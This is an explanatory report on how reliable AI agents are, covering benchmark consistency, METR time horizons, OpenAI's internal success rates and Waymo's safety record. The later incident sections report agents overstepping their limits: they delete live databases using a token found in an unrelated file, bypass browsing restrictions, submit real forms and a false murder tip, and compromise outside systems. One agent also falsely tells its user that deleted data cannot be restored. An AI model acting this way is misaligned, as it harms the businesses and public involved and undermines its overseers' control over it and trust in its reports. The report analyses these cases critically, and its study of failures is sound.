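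Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. They also used very different amounts of computing on identical tasks, particularly on GAIA, which makes it hard to budget for them. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to approach a task.

GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, both released in April 2026, succeed noticeably more often than their predecessors, but neither is more reliable on GAIA, according to Princeton HAL. No agent scores above 0.85 for overall reliability there.

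In Khanal and colleagues' tests, longer tasks hurt agents' performance far more in software engineering than in document processing.

### Which failures have disappeared

The τ-bench scores are precise enough to work out how many runs succeeded. They appear to come from three runs of each task, 78 in all, and not from the five that the paper describes. GPT-5.5's success rate of 79.5% is 62 out of 78, for example, and no whole number of successes out of 130 would give that figure. With three runs, a task with mixed results scores 1/9 for outcome consistency and any other task scores 1, so GPT-5.5's exact score of 0.829 means that it had mixed results on five tasks. The same calculation works for Princeton HAL's scores for Claude 3 Haiku and Princeton HAL's scores for GPT-5.2:

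| τ-bench, 26 airline tasks | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs out of 78 | 16 | 47 | 62 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Tasks with three successes | 1 to 3 | 12 or 13 | 18 or 19 |
| Tasks with mixed results | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Tasks with three failures | 16 to 18 | 7 or 8 | 2 or 3 |

Outcome consistency barely rose because consistent failure scores the same as consistent success. Claude 3 Haiku was fairly consistent because it nearly always failed. For a customer, the important change is the rise in tasks with three successes, from at most three to at least 18.

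However, the number of tasks with mixed results fell only from seven to five. Such tasks account for roughly half of GPT-5.5's 16 failures, compared with less than a quarter of Claude 3 Haiku's 62. Most of the failures that disappeared were ones a user could have learned to expect, so a larger share of those that remain come as a surprise. This may partly explain why Droege's customers complained about products that usually worked beautifully.

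The numbers are small, so a difference of one task could easily be chance. Agents are probably also less dependable than they look on some of the tasks with three successes, since an agent that succeeds at a task 90% of the time still has a 73% chance of three successes in a row.

### How far reliability lags behind accuracy

The overall reliability score is the average of the scores for consistency, predictability and robustness. On τ-bench it rose from 0.70 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.89 for GPT-5.5, while the success rate rose from 20.5% to 79.5%. Reliability had less room to improve, so its gain looks much smaller on a chart. The failure rate fell by 74%, and the gap between the reliability score and a perfect 1 fell by 63%. By that comparison, reliability improved only a little less than the success rate.

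The lag in reliability is clearer on GAIA. In Princeton HAL's results, the agent with the lowest success rate (12.9%) scores 0.69 for reliability, and the agent with the highest (79.2%) scores 0.84. The second agent fails 76% less often, but its reliability score is only 48% closer to a perfect 1. Another agent answers 26% of the questions correctly but scores 0.82 for reliability.

The evidence that reliability lags behind accuracy is fairly strong for open-ended work but weaker for structured customer service, where Rabanser and colleagues themselves call the gains moderate.

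### Faults and rewording

Nearly all the agents handled technical faults well. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 kept at least 95% of their success rate when tools failed, and all 15 kept at least 91% when data formats changed.

The fault test was easier than the 20% failure rate suggests. In the published procedure, the software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third, so only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would still have failed. The format changes were also limited, and Rabanser and colleagues say they left out many disruptions that agents meet in real use, such as a new version of a company's database.

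Rewording caused more trouble, especially on GAIA, where robustness scores range from 0.66 to 1.00 and even the agent with the best overall reliability lost 23% of its success rate. On τ-bench, most of the leading models lost little and GPT-5.5 lost nothing. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because an airline agent has few possible actions, which limits the damage from a slight misunderstanding. On GAIA, a slight misunderstanding can lead an agent to run a completely different search.

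The rewording itself may have caused some of the loss on GAIA. GPT-4o had instructions to keep every detail, but GAIA accepts only exact answers, so a good answer could be marked wrong if the reworded task described the required format less clearly. Real customers write vague requests too, but they would usually accept an answer in a slightly different format.

### Confidence

Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Part of the improvement seems to be a side effect of higher success rates, since an overconfident model that always stated the same confidence would become better calibrated as it succeeded more often. On τ-bench, calibration rose from 0.33 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.73 for GPT-5.2 and 0.89 for GPT-5.5. If these models were overconfident at every level of confidence, their scores imply an average stated confidence of roughly 90% in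 all three cases. That was far too high for Claude 3 Haiku, which succeeded only a fifth of the time, but not far from GPT-5.5's actual success rate.

Discrimination is more useful to a company that has to decide which results to check. It is measured by pairing every success with every failure and finding the share of pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success. Guessing would score about 0.5. GPT-5.5 scores 0.76 on GAIA and 0.72 on τ-bench. The τ-bench score is a clear improvement on GPT-5.2's 0.57, but GPT-5.5 was still at least as confident about the failure in about a quarter of pairs. On GAIA, discrimination has not improved much over the two years. The agent with the highest success rate scores 0.57, so its confidence is a poor guide to which answers need checking.

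Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that was consistently less confident on GAIA than its results justified. A company that sent low-confidence answers to a person for checking would therefore check more than necessary, which wastes time but is safer than checking too few. On τ-bench, the paper names only Opus 4.7 and its predecessor Opus 4.5 as even modestly able to identify their own likely failures, although GPT-5.5's score of 0.72 suggests it belongs with them.

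### Broken rules

The airline agents had to verify customers' identities, charge and refund the right amounts, make only changes that customers had authorised and resist pressure to make exceptions to the policy. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 50 of its 78 runs. GPT-5.2 did so in four runs and GPT-5.5 in five. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models.

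This is probably the clearest improvement in the study, but not all the remaining violations were trivial. Rabanser and colleagues rated the severity of each violation as 0.25 (low), 0.5 (medium) or 1 (high), and GPT-5.5's violations averaged 0.6. At its rate in the study, GPT-5.5 would break a rule in about 640 of 10,000 airline conversations as difficult as these.

These figures depend on the judgement of GPT-4o, which is older than most of the models it judged. Its mistakes matter more now that violations are rare. Three false alarms would hardly change Claude 3 Haiku's total of 50, but they would account for more than half of GPT-5.5's five. Rabanser and colleagues list the AI judge among the study's limitations and plan to compare its verdicts with people's.

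### Other setups and newer models

The study's two sets of tasks cover only a small part of what companies want agents to do, and neither involves medicine, defence or large sums of money. The study also tested each set with only one scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and organises its steps.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three setups across five models on the two easier levels of GAIA and found that changing the setup alone changed Claude Opus 4.7's success rate by up to 28 percentage points. The study measured accuracy, but consistency probably changes with the setup too. The Princeton scores therefore describe a model in one setup. A supplier such as Scale might get better results from the same model by building a setup for one customer's tasks, though it would need repeated tests to prove that.

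The overall score also depends on how much weight each dimension gets. Rabanser and colleagues weight consistency, predictability and robustness equally, but say users should adjust the weights to their needs. If consistency did not count at all, GPT-5.5 would move from eighth place on GAIA to roughly level with the best agent. Ignoring consistency would be quite reasonable for a research assistant whose answers somebody checks anyway, but few people would do so in critical work.

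In late November 2026, the dashboard still had no results for models released after May, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Judging by earlier releases, both probably succeed more often than the models in the study, but the GAIA results are a reason not to assume they are also more consistent.

### Whether high accuracy would be enough

Working on accuracy alone would make a model perfectly consistent if it got the model to succeed every time, but GPT-5.5 is far from that point. The range that Rabanser and colleagues set for AI working alone in high-stakes settings starts at 99.9%, and GPT-5.5's failure rate on τ-bench is about 200 times what that allows.

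How soon models could close that gap depends on which trend continues. If each tenfold cut in failures takes as long as the last, failures on τ-bench would fall to 0.1% in about eight years at the pace from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5. At the faster pace from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, which halved failures in a little over four months, that would take about three years. Each estimate is based on two models and 26 tasks, so neither is a reliable forecast. But the difference matters to a company deciding whether to wait, since three years would be soon enough to consider it and eight would be too long.

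The accuracy a company needs from an AI also depends on how much each mistake costs. In the earlier payments example, where the break-even error rate was 0.2%, an AI that was right 99.9% of the time would be worth using even if its failures were completely random. If a misdirected payment cost $10,000 instead of $1,000, the break-even rate would be 0.02% and the same AI would lose money.

The objection is therefore correct wherever an agent already succeeds often enough to make up for its mistakes. Where it doesn't, a company can still benefit from knowing which tasks the agent gets right every time. On τ-bench, for example, GPT-5.5 succeeded in all three runs on 18 or 19 kinds of request. After testing those many more times, a company could consider automating them and leave the others to its staff.

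## How often AI completes long and real tasks

Many of the jobs that companies want to give agents take a person hours, and agents succeed less often on longer jobs. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced a measure of this decline called the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). An agent's time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed at a given rate, with length measured by the time a human expert needs.

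### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, so a single slow attempt matters less than it would in an ordinary average. For tasks without reliable times, METR uses an expert's estimate.

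According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent attempts every task six times. A program scores the results, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent met the program's criteria without really doing the task. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks to 228, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more.

The last step is to fit a curve of success against task length. METR uses a logistic curve, which can be written as

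P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ˢ),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and s sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the formula gives 50%. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

The horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works on it. Agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks as long as its horizon, rather than being 50% on each one. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of similar length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

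### The horizon shrinks at 80%

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 set a record in late 2025 with a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. GPT-5 had already reached 25 minutes at 80%, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was more than twice as long as GPT-5's, but its 80% horizon was only two minutes longer.

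The next models did better at both levels. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached a horizon of about 16 hours at 50%. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, gives its 80% horizon as 4 hours. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argued against overreacting to the 16-hour result.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | How many times shorter at 80% |
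|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 14 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 16 h | about 4 h | 4 |

The first three rows are METR's original estimates, some of which it has since revised. The last column varies so much that it's hard to say whether the gap between the two horizons is growing or shrinking, but the gap is large for every model. For example, Opus 4.5 was said to be able to do five-hour tasks, but it could be expected to succeed four times out of five only on half-hour tasks.

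### Why METR does not publish a 99% horizon

A failure rate of one in five is still far too high for most critical uses. Marcus complains that there are no data for success rates of 95% or 99%, so nobody knows whether the trend continues there.

METR says that measuring a 99% horizon accurately would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short. Such short tasks are harder to design, and it is harder to time people on them reliably. The result would also depend heavily on the method of analysis and on any broken tasks. If 2% of the short tasks had a faulty answer key, even a perfect agent would appear to fail 2% of the time and would have no 99% horizon.

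Extending the fitted curves gives a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes for Mythos Preview and about 7 seconds for Opus 4.5. Neither figure is very reliable, because changes in the estimated 80% horizon have a much larger effect on the 99% horizon. For example, doubling the estimate of Opus 4.5's 80% horizon, from 27 to 54 minutes, would multiply its implied 99% horizon by ten.

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, because the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar. If Mythos Preview's 99% horizon was 10 minutes, and the best models' horizon doubled every four months from there, it would take nearly two years to reach a working day. However, nobody has measured that 10-minute starting point.

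### The 3/n rule

A tester can skip the curve and simply count failures, but this takes a lot of trials. Suppose an agent has a true failure rate p and each trial is independent. The chance that it completes n trials without failing is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If all n trials succeed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which the chance of n clean trials falls to 5%. For small p, this bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So a hundred clean trials show only that the failure rate is probably below 3%, and a thousand lower the bound to 0.3%. Showing three nines (99.9% reliability) therefore takes about 3,000 clean trials, or about 4,700 trials if one fails.

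METR's evaluation of a model involves roughly 1,000 runs. Even if an agent succeeded in all of them, that would not be enough to show that it is reliable enough for critical uses. If the runs were independent, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.3%, but the true bound would be weaker because six runs of the same task are not six independent trials. Counting each of the 228 tasks once gives a bound of 1.3%.

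Testing is much harder when the tasks are long. Timing one person on each of 3,000 eight-hour tasks would take about 12 years of full-time work. The trials also have to resemble the agent's eventual job. A company that processes thousands of similar invoices a week can collect such trials fairly easily, but an army planning for a type of war it has never fought cannot.

### How precise the estimates are

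The horizons that METR does publish are uncertain. Its 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model could do some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little evidence of the limits of the model's abilities. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

Estimates of time horizons also depend on the statistical method. A correction in March 2026 cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% (METR, 2026). In late November, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis, allowing for error in the human times. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less stable, and could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3 if the people METR timed were unusually slow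 or fast. Accounting for people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.

The trend is therefore better established than any model's exact score, but a company deciding whether to use a particular model today needs that model's score more than the trend.

### Tasks that need judgement

METR's original tasks are self-contained, and a program can check whether the agent has succeeded. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways these tasks differ from real work. For example, none involves dealing with other people or agents, and very few have serious consequences for mistakes. The latter difference matters here because Droege had in mind tasks that do have such consequences. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the quality of the whole result.

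METR addressed part of this problem on 20 November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgement than at coding, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review.

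In one of the new tasks, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In another, models designed tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level on test design that METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The two results on test design are hard to reconcile unless a design can pass the bar without being useful, but the rise over the year suggests that models' judgement is improving.

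One likely reason for the gap is that developers can automatically reward a model for a correct answer in mathematics or code, but not so easily for choosing a good research direction. A lot of critical work combines tasks that are easy to check with tasks that require judgment. For example, a program can check a doctor's dose calculation, but not whether it was wise to treat the patient.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

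OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) estimates how often agents completed, without help, real research tasks that OpenAI's staff gave them. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

The kind of work made a bigger difference than the length. This table combines three of OpenAI's figures with two more from a Russian-language article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026):

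| Type of task | Unaided success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of a model | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

A single success rate for "AI research" would hide these differences between tasks. A manager who saw only the 46% would underestimate how reliably the agents can watch a training run and overestimate how reliably they can write serving code.

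OpenAI described how it judged success in an earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026). An AI system went through records of researchers' sessions with agents, estimated how long a person would have needed for each task, and decided whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This could overstate the agents' success rate, since a researcher who gives up on a bad attempt may not leave a clear record of failure. The September report also found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

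OpenAI warned that the rise since March may partly reflect which tasks researchers chose to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). If a team gave its agents equal numbers of monitoring and serving-code tasks, they would succeed on 52% at OpenAI's rates. If the team then delegated three monitoring tasks for every serving-code task, the success rate would rise to about 66% without any improvement in the model. But OpenAI also said in September that researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks over time, which would make the agents' progress look slower than it was.

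These success rates are low, yet OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily. In October, the median researcher's daily use was worth $2,400 at list prices. Researchers said they would give up a median of 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months. This makes sense if most failures do little harm. Leaving aside running costs, an agent that succeeds 46% of the time is worth using as long as a failed attempt loses less than about 85% of what a successful one saves.

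AI agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that people have to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. OpenAI has experts who can supervise them, but a small clinic or a local council may not.

### Naam's critique

Naam argues that these data contradict the impression METR's chart gives. He calculates that agents at OpenAI reach 80% success only on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes. Google DeepMind published a similar chart for a single period when it released its Gemini Argon model, and Naam puts the equivalent figure at about nine minutes.

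Naam adjusted the 16-minute figure upwards from OpenAI's own data because ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools, rather than the agents, caused some of the failures. Naam adds that uncertainty about the size of this adjustment does not change the overall conclusion much.

A rough check gives a similar answer. A curve like METR's, drawn through OpenAI's success rates of 46% and 35%, passes through 50% at a little over two hours and 80% at about 16 minutes. The agreement with Naam's estimate is partly luck, because this calculation uses unadjusted figures and extends the curve to tasks far shorter than the two-hour ones. But success rates like these readily imply an 80% horizon of minutes.

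Naam's comparison with METR is more debatable. Naam writes that METR-style estimates at 80% are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, which implies horizons of roughly nine and six hours. Naam projected these estimates from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests, and METR did not measure them. METR's own 80% result for Mythos Preview, another company's model, is about 4 hours, or 15 times the OpenAI figure.

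Much of the gap may also come from how each side counts human time. METR times people who are new to the project, and says its two-hour tasks are best compared with what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Naam accepts an estimate that someone who knows the project could be up to ten times as fast. Dividing 33 by ten leaves a gap of about a factor of three, which is still substantial.

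Naam also says that the 80% horizon inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart predicted. This is weaker evidence because the mix of tasks was changing over those months. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones, and people disagree about how to interpret the difference, according to Newsroom America.

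This dispute matters less for critical uses than it may seem, because an agent fails one time in five at its 80% horizon, whether that horizon is 16 minutes or 4 hours. Naam's figures are more useful as a warning to buyers, who should test an agent on their own work before relying on a published horizon.

The newest models do not seem to have removed the need for that. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. On a test of financial and data analysis, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly all five times it tried them, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), which cites OpenAI.

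### Scale's own tests

Droege's own company had evidence of this kind. Scale Labs' *Papers*, the list of Scale's research publications, includes several tests of professional work from autumn 2025.

The Remote Labor Index, which Scale produced with the Center for AI Safety, tests agents on projects that freelancers had already completed for pay. People compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. Marcus guessed that Mythos Preview would score below 20%, and perhaps below 10%.

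The Professional Reasoning Benchmark, from November 2025, is closer to the critical uses that Droege describes. Professionals in law and finance wrote questions from their own fields and detailed criteria for marking the answers. On the hardest questions, the best initial scores were 0.39 out of 1 in finance and 0.37 in law. MCP-Atlas, published a month later, tests whether agents can use real software tools through a standard connection called the Model Context Protocol.

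First results like these go out of date quickly. On SWE-Bench Pro, Scale's test of long programming tasks, GPT-5 led in September 2025 with about 23%. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 80.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro 58.6%, according to Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*. The test setups may have differed, but that probably doesn't explain most of such a large increase. By Droege's interview in May, the previous autumn's scores were a poor guide to the best models.

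The tests partly support Droege's claim. Even an agent that scores 80.3% fails about one programming task in five, and few organisations would let it change critical software without review. But researchers deliberately make such tests difficult to tell the best models apart, and a low score on hard questions is little evidence of how a model would do on routine ones. Like other success rates, the scores also don't measure how much harm a wrong answer would do.

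Scale's tests, METR's tasks and OpenAI's records of its own research don't measure how often AI fails in critical systems already in use. To find that rate, a hospital or bank would have to count the mistakes that got past its own checks and record the harm each one caused.

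## Business use: failures, adoption and a working counterexample

Few companies publish counts of the mistakes their AI makes, so most of the public evidence comes from people describing a single serious failure they were involved in. These accounts can show how a failure happened and what would have prevented it, but not how often such failures happen, because people rarely write about the times an agent worked.

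### The deleted database at Replit

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was testing a Replit agent that builds software from a user's description. The project was under a "code and action freeze", so the agent was not supposed to change anything in the live system. But it still had access to the live database and deleted the data, which covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

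The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore an earlier version. He later found that he could, as he wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduces. If he had believed the agent, the loss might have become permanent. Lemkin told Fortune that he now knew to challenge such statements.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating test databases from live ones, improved its tools for restoring data and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Separating the databases would have prevented the deletion, because an agent cannot delete a live database it has no access to. The freeze was only an instruction, which an agent can ignore or misread.

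### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

A similar failure in April 2026 did more damage. PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* how the programming agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and backups in nine seconds.

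The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It set out to delete a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data, and looked for an access token, which works like a password. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also let the holder delete data. In a passage quoted by The Daily WTF, Crane says Railway gave no warning of this. Railway carried out the agent's command without asking for confirmation. The backups were on the same volume as the live data, so they were deleted too.

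The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. PocketOS's latest usable backup was three months old, and its staff started to rebuild the missing records by hand. Railway eventually recovered the data.

Several ordinary precautions would have contained the damage, such as a token limited to web domains or a backup stored elsewhere. Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but its API did not. Railway has since added the same delay to the API, according to Tom's Hardware, and now also delays backup deletions, according to daily.dev. Crane blamed these surrounding systems more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. The Daily WTF also criticised PocketOS for keeping the token in its code.

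The case is therefore as much an example of careless access as of unreliable AI. A junior programmer with the same token could have done the same harm. But most programmers would probably have asked somebody before using a token they found in an unrelated file, and a company that gives an agent access to its files has to plan for the agent not asking.

### Claude on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes cases in which its Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, accessed data that required a token or a fee, or got around limits on their browsing tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact.

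Most of the incidents in Anthropic's internal tests followed a pattern that the company calls "persistence", in which Claude cannot finish a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. In one test, a model submitted a real government form after it lost access to the practice copy, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. In another, Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission but submitted several times because it expected one more confirmation page.

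This problem is awkward to fix because persistence also makes agents useful. An agent that gave up at the first error message would complete few long tasks. Anthropic says it is repairing or removing training exercises that encourage Claude to get around restrictions.

The case that drew the most attention involved a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. On 18 July, Claude submitted a tip from a supposed witness who remembered seeing someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page, although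 the page contained no description of a suspect. Anthropic interprets the record as showing that Claude was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone.

The website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. Police officials did not explain why, so whether the filter would catch another false tip is unclear. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after Claude submitted it, according to the dates in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

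A technical block on submitting forms would have prevented the false tip, whereas a written list of forbidden actions will nearly always leave something out. Anthropic has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident that its monitoring catches such behaviour. In the company's tests, its new safeguards blocked every reported case, but it already knew about those cases, and future ones may differ.

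### From incidents to failure rates

Anthropic has also published the number of records it searched, which is rarer than publishing an incident report. In July 2026, it reported that three of its models had compromised real systems at three organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). It had reviewed more than 141,000 runs of cybersecurity tests. The models were supposed to attack practice targets. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. A search of 481 million transcripts found four incidents, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

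Three incidents in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000. Four in 481 million is about one in 120 million, a rate more than 2,500 times lower, although the same three models appear in both reports. The second rate is probably lower because the model had no opportunity to attack anything in most of the 481 million transcripts. To estimate the risk of giving an agent access to its systems, a company needs the failure rate among runs in which the agent could have done harm, and neither figure is that rate.

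A failure rate that is low per response can be much higher per job. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company's monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its completions, or individual responses. An agent can produce hundreds of responses in one job. If the rate were 0.01% and each response carried the same independent risk, the model would circumvent a restriction in about 2% of jobs with 200 responses.

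The same notes suggest that newer models are less destructive. In tests with Anthropic's programming tool, in which testers wrote the opening of the model's response, Mythos Preview behaved destructively 18–25% of the time, compared with 40–48% for Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS case. The tests were designed to provoke bad behaviour, so a company should expect far lower rates in normal use.

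Even less provocative tests may make agents look worse than they are. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did better in real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its results a lot, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. Some poor results may therefore come from models misunderstanding what a test is for. This is a reason for caution about Anthropic's cases, many of which come from tests, but it does not apply to Replit and PocketOS, where the agents were working on real companies' systems.

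### Why companies hold back

Droege told Axios that the risk of huge mistakes put customers off adopting AI. Lemkin made a similar complaint after the deletion, asking how anyone could use a tool in production "if it ignores all orders and deletes your database". Neither account comes from a representative sample of companies, and companies that talk to Scale are probably more likely than others to have a problem that Scale offers to solve.

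Larger surveys can also mislead, because reliability overlaps with the other common answers. A company that would need an extra employee to check every result may give cost as its reason. One that fears an agent will find a password, as happened at PocketOS, may choose security, and one with nobody able to set up a safe test environment may choose lack of skills. It would be more useful to ask companies whether they would go ahead if the AI made no serious mistakes and nothing else changed. Some would still say no, for instance because they can't let customer data leave their own computers or can't connect an agent to their old software.

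Adoption figures are even less direct evidence. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to US Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026 in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Unreliable AI might explain part of the difference, since programmers can test code before they use it, but a restaurant also has less work for AI to do than a software company. A bank that lets AI draft emails but keeps it away from payments still counts as a user, so Droege could be right about critical uses even if every American business used AI.

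Data on profits are similarly ambiguous. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the consultancy McKinsey found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit. Companies may be spending what they save on checking and correcting the AI's work. They may also have adopted it recently, used it only for small tasks or passed the savings on to their customers. McKinsey's figure stayed flat while models improved a great deal, which suggests that higher success rates don't quickly turn into profit. This delay would make sense if companies were worried about rare disasters, as Droege says, but also if they needed years to reorganise their work.

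### Waymo's driverless cars

Driving is clearly a critical use, because a mistake can kill someone, and here an AI system has a much better published record than people. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis without human drivers in several American cities. By the end of June 2026 they had covered 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its published percentages imply these totals:

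| Type of crash, whoever was at fault | Waymo | Expected with human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |

With only three serious crashes, luck may have played a part. But even if the true average for this distance were nine, about the highest statistically plausible number, it would still be roughly 85% below the human figure. Deaths are too rare to compare separately. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to have only about three deaths over the same distance.

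The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. Some probably happened when a human driver hit a Waymo from behind, which better driving software can only partly prevent.

#### Disputes about the human baseline

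The figures for human drivers come from police reports and mileage data for the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Busy city streets have more crashes per mile than quiet suburbs, so a national average would have made the comparison less fair.

Police never hear about many minor crashes, so Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes on the assumption that 32% go unreported. Without this adjustment, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, but Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower. Waymo makes no such adjustment for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags, where its advantage is as large or larger.

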